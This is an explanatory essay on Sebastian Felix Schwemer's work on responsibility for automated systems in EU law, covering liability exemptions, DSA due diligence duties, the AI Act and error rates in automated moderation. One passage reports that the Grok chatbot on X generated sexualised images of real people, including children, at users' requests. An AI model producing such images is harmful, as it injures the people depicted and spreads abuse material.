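# Sebastian Felix Schwemer on responsibility for automated systems in EU digital law

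## Who is Schwemer, and which EU laws are at issue?

Sebastian Felix Schwemer is a legal scholar who studies how European Union (EU) law regulates online platforms, automated content moderation and artificial intelligence. He has been Professor of Law and Technology at BI Norwegian Business School since 2025. His staff page there, *Sebastian Felix Schwemer*, also lists him as on leave from the University of Copenhagen, where he directed the Centre for Information and Innovation Law from 2022 to 2024. He advised the European Commission, the EU's executive, on its proposal for the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to the contributors' notes in Quintais's *From the DMCA to the DSA* (2024). In 2020, the year of that proposal, he also wrote a report for the Commission with Tobias Mahler and Håkon Styri on intermediaries that do not host content. His research therefore assesses a law he advised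 on. He criticised the draft in *Recommender Systems in the EU* (2021), finding its rules on risk assessment vague and asking whether its rules on recommender systems should apply only to the largest platforms.

No single work by Schwemer gives a full account of who must answer for automated decisions, so his position has to be reconstructed from separate papers, some of them co-authored. He holds that EU law now regulates how companies design and run automated systems, in addition to its older rules on when they are liable for what users post. He wants regulation of automated moderation to focus on decision quality, meaning how closely outcomes match a correct application of the law, because complaint procedures correct wrong decisions without improving the initial ones. He and the legal scholar Ida Koivisto argue in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that a duty to involve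 a human gives real protection only if the law is clear about what that human is there to do. Schwemer does not link these papers himself, but read together, their claims put the main burden on the company that builds or runs a system, and a lesser one on the user who complains or the employee who checks.

### One platform, two automated systems

An invented case helps to distinguish the laws. A social platform lets anyone in the EU post text, pictures and video. It deletes posts using a classifier bought from a vendor, a program that sorts posts into permitted and forbidden. It ranks the remaining posts with a recommender system that its own engineers built. A user posts an illegal threat against a local politician. The classifier lets it through, which is a false negative (illegal content wrongly left up), and the recommender system places it in thousands of feeds. Another user posts a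 lawful parody of such threats, and the classifier deletes it, which is a false positive (lawful content wrongly removed).

EU law defines both of the platform's systems. Article 3 of the adopted DSA, in the text from the Council of the European Union (2022), defines content moderation as activities, automated or not, that aim to detect and act against content that is illegal or breaks a service's terms. The measures include removal, demotion, loss of advertising income and account suspension. The same article defines a recommender system as a fully or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information to its users or to set the order and prominence of that information. The categories overlap when the platform moves a suspect post down the feed, because it is then using its recommender system to moderate content.

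The politician may want damages from the platform, which raises the question of liability for a post. The parodist may want to know why the post disappeared and how to get it back, and that depends on the platform's duties in running its service. A regulator might ask whether the vendor tested the classifier on parody before selling it, a question about duties in designing a system. These questions fall mostly under three different laws.

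### The e-Commerce Directive

For two decades, the starting point for the politician's claim was the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. It covers intermediary services, which transmit, cache or host information that their users supply. For each of these activities, a liability exemption, or safe harbour, protects the intermediary from liability for users' illegal content if it meets set conditions. A company that only transmits data, such as an internet access provider, keeps the exemption if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it or alter the data. Caching means making temporary copies so that data reaches the next user faster. A company that caches data must, among other conditions, leave the copies unmodified and delete them quickly once it learns that the original is gone.

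The social platform is a host because it stores information at its users' request. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* (2025) explains that, under Article 14 of the Directive, a host is not liable for illegal content if it does not know of it, or if it acts quickly to remove it or block access once it does. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Google France v. Louis Vuitton* and *L'Oréal v. eBay* that a service cannot rely on this exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of or control over the content. Article 15 bars member states from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store. The Directive therefore never required the platform to run a classifier over every post, although a court could still order it to take down a particular one.

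In their chapter of the volume that Quintais edited, Eric Goldman and Schwemer call the notice-and-takedown scheme of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 the blueprint for the European exemptions. The American scheme covers only copyright, whereas the Directive covers every kind of illegal content, including counterfeit goods and threats.

The exemptions specify only when an intermediary *cannot* be liable. A platform that loses its exemption may still not be liable, because whether it owes the politician anything depends on other rules, usually the national law on threats, defamation or damages.

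### The Digital Services Act

The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, and it has applied in full since 17 February 2024. It kept the exemptions with few changes, in Articles 4 to 6 of the adopted text, and Article 8 repeats the ban on general monitoring duties. Article 7 adds that a service does not lose its exemption solely because it looks for illegal content on its own initiative, for example with a classifier it has bought, provided that it does so diligently and in good faith.

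The recitals, which are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, help determine whether the platform knew about the threat. Under recital 22, a platform does not have specific knowledge just because it is generally aware that its service contains illegal posts, or because it recommends posts based on users' profiles. So the platform does not lose the exemption just because its recommender system spread the threat. It could lose the exemption after a notice from the politician, if the notice is detailed enough for a diligent company to see, without close legal study, that the post is clearly illegal. From then on, the platform has to act quickly.

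The case is harder when the classifier rates the threat as probably illegal, but the score falls just short of the threshold for deletion and no employee looks at it. Under Recital 22, a company can gain knowledge through its own investigations. But the DSA has no rule on whether a score that nobody has read counts as actual knowledge, which is a significant gap for a platform that moderates mostly by software.

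The larger change is a set of due diligence obligations, which govern how a company runs its service whether or not it is liable for a given piece of content. According to Recital 41, liability and due diligence need separate assessment. The obligations depend on the type and size of the service, and each level in the table adds to the ones above it.

| Services covered | Examples | Main duties added (adopted text) |
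|---|---|---|
| All intermediary services | Internet access providers, domain name registries | Contact points; terms that explain moderation, including algorithmic decisions; yearly reports on moderation (Articles 11–15) |
| Hosting services | Web hosts, cloud storage | A channel for reporting illegal content; a statement of reasons when the host restricts a user's content (Articles 16–17) |
| Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public | Social networks, marketplaces, app stores | Internal complaints and out-of-court dispute settlement; disclosure of the main parameters of recommender systems (Articles 20, 21 and 27) |
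| Very large online platforms and search engines | Services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated | Yearly assessment of systemic risks, and measures to reduce them (Articles 34–35) |

The threshold of 45 million is about a tenth of the EU's population. In 2023 the Commission designated twenty very large online platforms and two search engines, while very small platforms are exempt from most of the duties, as *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* notes.

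The social platform belongs at least in the third row, which includes duties that help the parodist. The platform must tell the parodist that it deleted the post and why, even if software alone made the decision. It must also offer an internal complaint procedure in which qualified staff supervise the outcome. This is human review, the re-examination of a decision after a complaint. If the Commission has designated the platform as very large, it must also examine whether the design of its recommender and moderation systems adds to risks such as the spread of illegal content or harm to freedom of expression. A platform that fails in these duties can be fined, so it could keep its exemption for the threat and still be fined for not giving the parodist an explanation.

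Schwemer's 2021 work cites the Commission's draft of the DSA, and the article numbers have since changed. The risk assessment now in Article 34, for example, was in Article 26 of the draft. Some of the substance also changed. Draft Article 29 required only very large online platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems, while Article 27 of the adopted law extends that duty to online platforms in general. This change went in the direction of the question Schwemer had raised.

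### The AI Act

The parodist's post was removed because a classifier could not tell parody from a threat, and the fault may lie in how the vendor built the classifier. The AI Act sets duties for building such systems. The EU adopted it in 2024 and has been revising it under a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus. The Act is modelled on product-safety law, which makes manufacturers of goods such as machinery or toys meet certain requirements before selling them.

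The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. Schwemer described the levels as they appeared in the 2021 draft, and the adopted law keeps the same basic scheme. The top level covers practices that the law prohibits; the draft's examples included systems that use subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a harmful way. The second level covers high-risk systems, which fall into categories listed in the Act. Companies may sell and use them only if the systems meet requirements such as risk management, quality control of training data, and human oversight, meaning that people can supervise the system in use. The draft listed eight high-risk areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Systems at the third level carry only transparency duties; for example, people should know they are dealing with a machine. The draft set no specific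 obligations for the remaining systems, which pose minimal risk.

Duties under the Act also depend on a company's role. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer uses it. (The 2021 draft called the deployer the "user", which is confusing in a debate about platforms, where users are the people who post.) For the classifier, the vendor is the provider and the platform is the deployer. For the recommender system, the platform is both, since it built the system and runs it under its own name. The DSA uses "provider" to mean a company that offers an intermediary service, so for the classifier the platform is a provider under the DSA and a deployer under the AI Act.

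Whether any of this helps the parodist depends on the level of risk. Schwemer concluded from the draft Act that recommender systems for shopping or entertainment would seemingly fall outside the high-risk list. He thought the same of algorithmic content moderation and found that omission potentially surprising, because a high error rate can affect freedom of expression. If the adopted Act's list has the same reach, the Act does not require the vendor to manage the classifier's risks or check its training data for parody. The DSA does not directly fill the gap, since it applies to intermediary services and a company that only sells moderation software does not offer one. The remaining pressure on the vendor comes through its customers. A very large platform has to reduce the risks that its systems create, and Article 35 of the DSA names testing and adapting algorithmic systems as one way to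 do so. Such a platform has good reason to write testing requirements into its contract with the vendor, though a smaller platform has less reason to do so.

Two provisions from other laws may also apply to the platform. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Where an exception applies, the article can still require human intervention in the decision. Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes services that share large amounts of users' uploads directly liable for copyright infringements, without the hosting exemption, unless they make best efforts to obtain licences and to keep infringing works off the service.

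## How did responsibility move from liability for content to duties about systems?

Article 17 of the Copyright Directive is a liability rule, but large platforms can hardly comply with it without software. They must make best efforts to keep infringing works off their services, and staff cannot compare millions of uploads with rights holders' catalogues by hand, so platforms usually install filters. In *To Host or Not to Host* (2025), Van de Kerkhof accepts that Article 17 may require automated filtering, but adds that the EU's Court of Justice upheld the article in 2022 because its other provisions protect lawful uploads.

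### Liability as a reason to automate

The e-Commerce Directive put a milder version of this pressure on the invented social platform. The platform was liable for the threat against the politician only if it knew about the threat and left it up, and national law set the consequence. Van de Kerkhof explains that a host could owe damages if it was merely aware of facts that made the illegality apparent, and could also face criminal liability if it had actual knowledge. The Directive set no penalty for deleting the parody, so a cautious company had reason to delete in doubtful cases.

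Court orders can add to the pressure. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), a defamation case, the Court of Justice held that an order to remove a post may extend to identical and similar posts, provided that the host does not have to judge for itself what is similar. The legal scholar Ruth Janal, whom Van de Kerkhof cites, objects that a host cannot find similar posts without filters, and that filters may judge context badly. Such an order could easily lead a classifier to delete a parody of a threat, because its wording resembles a threat even though its context differs.

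Schwemer wrote about the turn to software before the Commission proposed the DSA, in *Leaving the European Safe Harbor, Sailing Towards Algorithmic Content Regulation* (2019, with Thomas Riis). He cites that paper in his 2021 article when he notes that EU lawmakers were paying more attention to automation, including automated moderation. In *Automation in Moderation* (2020), Bloch-Wehba recommended that new rules for intermediaries include checks on automation, such as transparency duties and procedural safeguards, both of which the DSA contains.

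### The DSA's duties about systems

Before the DSA, some companies feared that if they searched for illegal posts, a court would treat them as active and deny them the exemption. Van de Kerkhof thinks the fear had little basis even then. Article 7 of the adopted DSA removes it, but does not protect a company from liability for what it finds. If a moderator opens the threat to check it for nudity, reads it and lets it pass, the politician can still argue that the platform knew about the threat from that moment. Critics also doubt whether Article 7 helps a host that removes some illegal posts after a notice but misses identical ones, because the article covers only diligent efforts.

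Under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, a platform's duties no longer depend on whether it knew about a particular post. Palumbo (2026) explains in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* that the yearly risk assessment covers the design, functioning and use of the whole service. Outside auditors check the platform's work, and the Commission supervises it. The DSA names risks that every assessment must cover, but the list is open-ended. Palumbo also finds no indication that a platform must reduce every risk it identifies. It can choose which risks to tackle and how, subject to the Commission's supervision.

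If the invented platform is very large, it is therefore responsible for how its feed spreads threats in general. It might have to find out whether posts that provoke anger spread further than others, or whether its classifier misses threats in less common languages. It can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if it fails to meet these duties. The fine does not compensate the politician, although Article 54 lets users claim separately for damage that a breach of the DSA has caused them.

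In its case against Meta, the Commission objects to how the company handled the risk of scam advertisements and does not try to hold it liable for any single one. Millions of these advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had produced billions of impressions in the EU, according to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 3 December 2026). The Commission objects that Meta did not properly assess how likely and how severe the risk was, and that the risk stayed largely the same through the company's first four yearly reports. It also faults Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that post scams in bulk.

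Two cases against TikTok concern the design of the app. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that features such as infinite scroll, which keeps loading new videos, could put users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In November the Commission objected to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender system (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Like the finding against Meta, these were preliminary, and companies can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

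### Schwemer's 2021 article on recommender systems

Schwemer's 2021 article is subtitled *From Responsibility to Regulation*, which describes the change he expected. He wrote that EU lawmakers had until then neglected recommender systems and that legal compliance had mostly meant data protection. Yet these systems already shaped much of what people watched. Netflix said in 2015 that its system influenced about 80% of the hours streamed, and in 2018 YouTube gave a figure of 70% of viewing time.

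In his reading, the DSA draft gave users information and some choice. Besides disclosing the main parameters of their recommender systems, very large platforms had to offer at least one option that did not rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Schwemer found several weaknesses in these rules:

- The draft did not define "main parameters", and it was unclear whether a platform had to disclose who else could influence them. Spotify, for instance, had begun to let rights holders influence its recommendations.
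- A general description in the terms and conditions was enough. Users had no right to learn why a particular item appeared in their feed, although the draft did require hosts to explain removals.
- The rules covered only platforms that spread users' content. Netflix and Spotify fell outside them because they provide the content themselves, a distinction that Schwemer thought reasonable.

Schwemer noticed that the draft's risk assessments went further than its other rules, because they seemed to cover harmful but lawful content, such as disinformation.

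The draft AI Act covered the design and development of AI systems. It put the duties for high-risk systems on companies in the supply chain and on professional users, and it gave no rights to the people a system affects. Those duties would not have applied to most recommender systems, though a tool that finds case law for a court might have counted as high-risk.

Schwemer also considered whether other parts of the draft could apply to recommender systems. The ban on subliminal manipulation might cover some social media feeds, but its scope was vague, and a recital referred to an *intention* to distort behaviour. Providers of low-risk systems could adopt the high-risk requirements voluntarily. A duty to tell people they were dealing with a machine would have had little effect, because users already know that no human picks their recommendations.

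He concluded that the two drafts had a "likely small" overlap, consisting of very large platforms' recommender systems that were also high-risk AI systems. Automated moderation was also absent from the high-risk list. He expressed surprise at this in only one footnote and did not argue for adding moderation to the list. He proposed instead that lawmakers identify basic principles for all recommender systems, for example on transparency, and add specific rules for content such as news or hate speech.

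### How the adopted laws compare

The adopted DSA meets some of Schwemer's objections. Article 27 now applies beyond the largest platforms, and it specifies that the main parameters must include the criteria that matter most in selecting what a user sees and the reasons for their relative importance. Article 38 still requires only very large platforms and search engines to offer the option without profiling. Neither article gives anyone a right to an explanation of an individual recommendation, so the politician cannot use them to find out why the feed showed the threat to thousands of people, although the parodist can find out why the platform deleted the parody.

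Schwemer's complaint that the risk assessments were vague still applies. Eder (2024), in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, writes that the adopted law sets out their standards and processes only "in broad strokes". The Commission is now supplying some of the detail through its cases against Meta and TikTok.

During the negotiations on the AI Act, Green members of the European Parliament proposed an amendment that would have closed the gap between the two laws by listing very large platforms' recommender systems as high-risk, but it failed. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU's AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions*, suggests that these systems could still count as high-risk because the list's wording on access to self-employment is vague. The argument would presumably be that a feed determines whether people who earn their living from videos can reach an audience.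 That is a weak basis for regulating a whole social network, and it would not help the parodist, who posted for fun.

Some of the other changes matter more. The adopted ban on manipulation covers techniques that have the effect of materially distorting behaviour, so a regulator does not have to prove intention, although it must still show significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. The Act also gives individuals rights that the draft did not. Under Article 85, anyone who believes that a company has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system for a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Neither right helps the parodist much as long as moderation stays off the high-risk list, because Article 86 would not apply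 and a complaint under Article 85 requires a breach of duty. A vendor that neglects the duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the vendor of the classifier does not owe those duties.

Article 2(5) of the AI Act leaves the DSA's liability exemptions unaffected. A platform therefore does not lose its protection against the politician's claim merely because it breaches the AI Act.

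Schwemer's conclusion that the overlap is small is out of date in one respect. The 2021 draft of the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Article 55 of the adopted Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class that depends on capabilities and reach, to assess and reduce that risk. Palumbo finds that this duty and the DSA's risk duties largely protect the same interests. Recital 118 is meant to prevent duplicate work. A very large platform or search engine that embeds such a model and complies with the DSA's risk duties is presumed to have met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Palumbo's example is Imagine, a generative AI feature in Instagram and Facebook.

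### Should a careless platform lose its exemption?

A platform can breach its due diligence obligations, pay a fine and still rely on the liability exemption when the politician sues. Schwemer's 2021 article does not discuss whether this should be possible, and other legal scholars disagree about it.

Van de Kerkhof wants courts to deny the liability exemption to negligent hosts. His best argument concerns notices, the main way hosts learn about illegal content. If the reporting form is hard to find, a host receives fewer notices, knows about less illegal content, and is less likely to lose its exemption. A company can thus gain from breaking Article 16 of the DSA, which requires an accessible way to report content. Under an earlier German law, Facebook made its form for reporting illegal content much harder to reach than its form for reporting breaches of its own terms, and users filed fewer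 notices of illegality as a result. Later studies found similar faults in how Facebook and TikTok implemented Article 16.

He also argues that platforms earn money from illegal posts while the victims bear the harm, and that platforms have far more control over content than they had in 2000. They now upload roughly ten billion moderation decisions to the DSA's public database every six months, most of them automated.

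Recital 41 and Article 54 of the DSA keep liability for content separate from duties about systems, which the legal scholar Martin Husovec calls "accountability-but-not-liability". There are good reasons to separate them. If a company could lose its liability exemption through any breach, one that filed a transparency report late might become liable for child abuse images it had never seen. Platforms facing that risk would delete anything doubtful, including parody. In its impact assessment for the draft DSA, the Commission considered tying the exemption to the new duties but rejected the idea, partly because it would leave companies uncertain about their legal position. Wilman (2021), a Commission lawyer writing in a personal capacity, notes that the proposal left the exemption essentially unchanged because the Commission saw it as an established "foundation of the digital economy".

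The example of the late report does not refute Van de Kerkhof's proposal, since he would mainly count duties that bear directly on illegal content, such as Article 16 and the duty in Article 23 to suspend users who frequently post it. His case is persuasive for a broken reporting form, because a company should not benefit from ignorance it caused. The argument from better technology is weaker. If owning a good classifier meant the platform should have known about the threat, it would have to run the classifier over every post to be safe, and Article 8 bars general monitoring duties. Recital 41 is an obstacle even to the narrow version of the proposal, so establishing it would probably take a Court of Justice ruling or an amendment.

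### When the service helps to produce the content

The hosting exemption assumes that a user supplies the content and the company stores it. That assumption is harder to maintain because data protection law can make a host responsible for what users post, and a service can use generative AI to create the content itself.

The first problem arose in *X v. Russmedia Digital*, which the Court of Justice decided on 2 December 2025. Someone had used a Romanian marketplace to post a false advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The company removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The e-Commerce Directive's liability exemption normally requires prompt removal. But the Court held that the marketplace was itself a controller of the personal data in the advertisement under the GDPR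 and could not use the exemption to avoid a controller's duties. Before publishing advertisements, it must identify those that contain sensitive data and check that the advertiser is the person shown or has that person's explicit consent.

*Russmedia* imposes a duty about the design of a system, but the duty comes from data protection law and applies regardless of the platform's size. The Court did not regard this duty as general monitoring, yet a marketplace can hardly identify the sensitive advertisements without screening all of them. The ruling's implications for social networks are less clear. The Court relied partly on terms of use that let Russmedia exploit the advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and many social networks have similar terms.

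The Grok case raises the second problem. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its AI chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse were generated and spread on X. A user supplied the photograph and the instruction, but Grok made the image, so it is doubtful whether the image counts as information "provided by" a user under Article 6 of the DSA. The Commission can investigate without settling that point, because the systemic-risk duties apply whether or not X is liable for any given image. Vergnolle sees the investigation as a stress test of those duties, and on 3 December 2026 she still considered it an open question whether they would be enforced effectively. An EU ban on AI "nudification"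 tools took effect the same week.

OpenAI's ChatGPT has no comparable feed of users' posts, which makes it harder to classify. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online *search engine*, and it must comply with the additional duties by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search.

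The platform label would probably have given OpenAI less protection from liability than Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. Platforms are a kind of host, and the hosting exemption covers only content that users supply, so it would not obviously cover answers that ChatGPT generates.

The more important question for the risk duties is whether they cover the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including it, because Article 34 covers both a service and its "related systems". If the Commission agrees, OpenAI will have to assess how its chatbot's design affects matters such as elections, public health and the well-being of minors. If it does not, the assessment will centre on how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites web sources, and much of the rest will be left to the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

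## How many errors may automated moderation make, and who bears them?

A platform can meet every duty in the DSA and still delete a parody or leave up a threat, because no classifier is right every time. In a 2024 article on decision quality, Schwemer asks how many of these mistakes EU law tolerates. He writes about copyright, where automated moderation is especially advanced. YouTube introduced Content ID, which compares uploads with a catalogue of protected works, in 2007. Most of his reasoning also applies to threats and other illegal posts.

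### Fidelity to the law as a benchmark

Schwemer measures the quality of a decision by how faithfully it follows the law, whether a person or a program makes it. Content is either illegal or lawful, and the platform either removes it or leaves it up, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The platform removes it | The platform leaves it up |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | True positive (correct) | False negative, such as the threat |
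| Lawful content | False positive, such as the parody | True negative (correct) |

Schwemer considers both kinds of error harmful. Some people would dispute this for copyright, since a film that stays online illegally reaches a larger audience. He replies that this access harms copyright holders and, in the long run, culture.

Schwemer states openly that the model assumes existing copyright law strikes the right balance between rights holders and the public. He leaves aside the "upstream" question of whether it does. A platform that perfectly enforced a bad law would therefore get a perfect score. This simplification is reasonable for comparing two filters but less suitable for judging how freely people can speak, particularly in a country with a harsh law on insulting politicians.

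### How much error the laws allow

The DSA sets no maximum error rate. Under Recital 26, which concerns voluntary searches for illegal content, technology should be "sufficiently reliable" to "limit to the maximum extent possible the rate of errors". Schwemer finds these two phrases hard to reconcile, and suggests that reading them as requiring a high industry standard might be workable.

Article 15(1)(e) requires services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools, but it sets no method for calculating them. Schwemer points out that a platform that discovers a wrong decision while preparing its report will probably correct it, and that it is unclear whether the mistake then still counts.

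Under Article 14(4), a service must enforce its terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. Schwemer sees an implied link to error rates here. A service whose classifier regularly deletes lawful satire hardly shows such regard. But the article is vague, and in a 2022 analysis of the draft version, he and João Pedro Quintais doubted that it would restrain large platforms. The DSA's provisions on error rates also do not distinguish between false positives and false negatives.

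The Copyright Directive is much stricter on paper. Suppose the parodist posts a video that mocks the politician to the tune of a hit song, and the record company has asked the platform to keep the song off its service. Article 17(4) requires the platform to make best efforts to do so. Article 17(7) adds that the platform's cooperation with the record company must not block lawful uploads, and requires member states to protect parody, quotation and several other uses. According to Article 17(9), the Directive "shall in no way affect legitimate uses". Read literally, these provisions allow almost no wrongful blocking.

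Schwemer thinks the sentence in Article 17(9) is better read as applying beyond complaints after a removal, though one could argue for the narrower reading because the preceding sentences concern only such complaints. The sentence refers to the whole Directive, and it also contains a data protection rule that would make little sense if the sentence covered only complaints. In its guidance, the Commission likewise says that restoring lawful content afterwards is not enough, and that platforms should in principle automatically block only manifestly infringing uploads. Yet Schwemer accepts that nobody can avoid every error, with or without software.

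### The Court's answer on upload filters

In 2019 Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) to annul the filtering duties in Article 17 of the Copyright Directive, arguing that platforms could comply only by scanning everything their users upload. The Court largely accepted this description in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022). Platforms have to check uploads in advance, and neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative to automated tools. The Court also held the EU's lawmakers responsible for the resulting limit on freedom of expression, but it upheld Article 17 because of its safeguards.

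Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, who gave the Court an independent opinion before it ruled, rejected the French government's argument that platforms could block every upload that reproduces a protected work and let users complain. He reasoned that many users would not complain because they do not know whether their use is legal. A post about current events may also be worthless by the time the platform restores it.

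In his view, Article 17 could require platforms to block only uploads that are identical to a protected work or differ insignificantly from it. An ambiguous upload, such as a possible parody, should go online. A filter could apply this rule by automatically blocking only uploads above a certain match rate, and users could flag their own uploads as parody so that a person checks them. A negligible number of false positives would not make a filter unlawful, but platforms should not use filtering technology for a type of work if it cannot avoid a significant rate of false positives.

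The CJEU did not adopt these remarks on error rates, although its reasoning is similar. Platforms need only make their best efforts against infringing works, but Article 17(7) "prescribes a specific result to be achieved" for lawful uploads. The Court repeated that filters are incompatible with freedom of expression if they cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content. It also held that platforms cannot be required to block content if they would have to make an independent legal assessment to find it unlawful.

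Schwemer thinks the Court avoided the hardest part. Recognising a parody usually takes that kind of assessment, so the ruling seems to leave little room for automation. But the Court also relied on complaint procedures, which users need only if filters sometimes block lawful uploads. The Court therefore seems to accept some errors without saying how many.

He also concludes from the opinion that the acceptable rates for the two kinds of error may differ, citing a passage in which the Advocate General tolerates some over-blocking to protect rights holders. But the opinion as a whole favours avoiding over-blocking. The Advocate General wrote that lawmakers considered false positives more serious than false negatives, so in a doubtful case the platform should leave the parodist's song online. Schwemer leaves open whether the same protection applies when a platform voluntarily filters more than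 Article 17 requires.

### Why a low error rate can mislead

Even a precise legal limit on errors would be of little use if platforms could meet it without treating anyone better. In a hypothetical case, Platform A removes 1,000,000 items, 2,000 of them wrongly, for an error rate of 0.2%. Platform B removes 10,000 items, also 2,000 of them wrongly, for a rate of 20%. Platform A's rate is a hundred times lower, but both have wronged the same number of people. If 990,000 of the items Platform A removed were posted by bots and correctly removed, its error rate for everyone else is also 20%.

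Schwemer makes this argument with the example of bots that post millions of plainly infringing works. He concludes that an error rate means little unless we also know the number of decisions. If 0.1% (again an illustrative figure) of the roughly ten billion decisions that platforms report every six months were wrong, that would be ten million mistakes.

His other factor is how much harm an error does and whether that harm can be repaired. For hate speech or images of child sexual abuse, he thinks society might accept more wrongful removals, because leaving such content up does serious and lasting harm, while delaying a lawful post for a check may do little harm. Copyright infringement mostly causes financial loss, which compensation can repair, so there is less reason to risk deleting lawful posts. But the Advocate General's point about current events shows that delay can be harmful too.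 If the platform holds back a parody of the politician until after an election, restoring it does not undo the harm.

Complaints are only a starting point for counting errors, because many users never complain. If users contest 10,000 of a million removals and the platform reverses 3,000, a regulator cannot infer from the 30% reversal rate how many of the other 990,000 removals were wrong. Schwemer suggests checking the legality of a random sample of decisions instead.

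The word "accuracy" in Article 15 causes a further problem. In statistics it means the share of all decisions that are correct, and Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, show that a filter can score highly on this measure and still work badly. They built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which human raters had labelled about 100,000 as toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but a filter that removed nothing would have scored about 94%, because most comments were not toxic. The keyword filter caught only 33% of the toxic comments, and 42% of the comments it removed were not toxic.

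They propose that platforms report two other measures:

- Precision is the share of removed posts that really were illegal: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives). It falls when the platform deletes more lawful posts.
- Recall is the share of all illegal posts that the platform removed: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives). It falls when the platform misses more illegal posts.

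A platform can usually improve precision at the expense of recall, or the reverse. Raising the score at which the classifier deletes a post would spare more parodies but miss more threats. Publishing both measures would make that choice visible. An early draft of the Commission's reporting template asked only for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate", which would let platforms choose the most flattering calculation. Precision does not solve the bot problem, though, because Platform A's precision would be 99.8% and Platform B's 80%. Regulators would still need the volume of removals, and preferably separate figures for bots.

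Measuring recall takes a lot of work because people have to search for illegal posts among those still online. If one in a thousand of these posts is illegal, estimating that share to within 20% takes a random sample of about 96,000 posts. Wei and colleagues reduce the work by having a classifier sort posts into groups by how likely they are to break the rules. People then label a sample from each group, taking more posts from the groups where it is least certain whether a post breaks the rules.

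They tested the method on personal attacks in six Reddit communities, where it needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling. Moderation had removed an estimated 10% of the attacks in a politics forum and 84% in a legal advice forum. Both figures include removals by human moderators, and both are upper limits because the calculation treats every removal as correct. Still, the gap suggests that a single figure for a whole platform could hide large differences between its communities.

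### When the correct answer is unclear

All these measures depend on knowing which posts were illegal. Wei and colleagues chose personal attacks partly because people tend to agree on what counts as one. They urge regulators to be careful about demanding recall figures for illegal content, because someone would first have to turn the legal definitions into instructions that people without legal training can apply. Such instructions would be hard to write for the parody of a threat, which is lawful only because of its context.

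Schwemer concedes that some cases need an expert or a court, but he still models every case as having one right answer. A court can eventually supply that answer, but the platform has to decide without a ruling. The answer may also depend on the country, since copyright exceptions differ between member states.

Disagreement among raters also affects the measured results. In the data from news sites, a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters said so. A stricter rule would have left fewer toxic comments and changed the results for the same filter. The same problem would arise if a panel of lawyers judged parodies. One solution is to adapt the Advocate General's distinction, count errors only where the lawyers agree, and report disputed cases separately. The benchmark would then be measurable, but it would leave out many of the parodies and quotations that most need protection.

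Measuring errors against a platform's own terms creates a different problem, because the platform can change them. Schwemer accepts the terms as a benchmark for the sake of argument, since the law lets platforms set rules that go beyond it, such as Instagram's policy on nudity. Compliance with terms is also easier to measure, since the platform has already turned them into working instructions. But if the platform bans all jokes about violence, deleting the parody no longer counts as an error, and the error rate falls without helping the parodist. Article 14(4) of the DSA sets only a vague limit on this. Platforms should therefore report errors under the law and errors under their terms separately.

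### Who bears the errors

Schwemer thinks users bear the larger share of the risk, because complaint procedures and transparency only reduce the effects of a mistake after the platform has made it. A user whose parody is wrongly deleted has to notice the deletion, understand the reasons for it, complain and wait. A politician who is threatened has a similar burden when the platform leaves the threat up.

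A platform could use successful complaints to retrain its classifier, and published error rates might embarrass it into doing so. This is consistent with Schwemer's claim, since he says only that these mechanisms have no *direct* effect on the first decision. Any indirect effect depends on the platform's willingness to learn from them.

He also suggests sharing the risk. When a classifier's result is uncertain, the platform could show the work to fewer people until an expert decides. This is better for the parodist's song than deletion, but the parodist still loses listeners, and a slow review could make that loss permanent.

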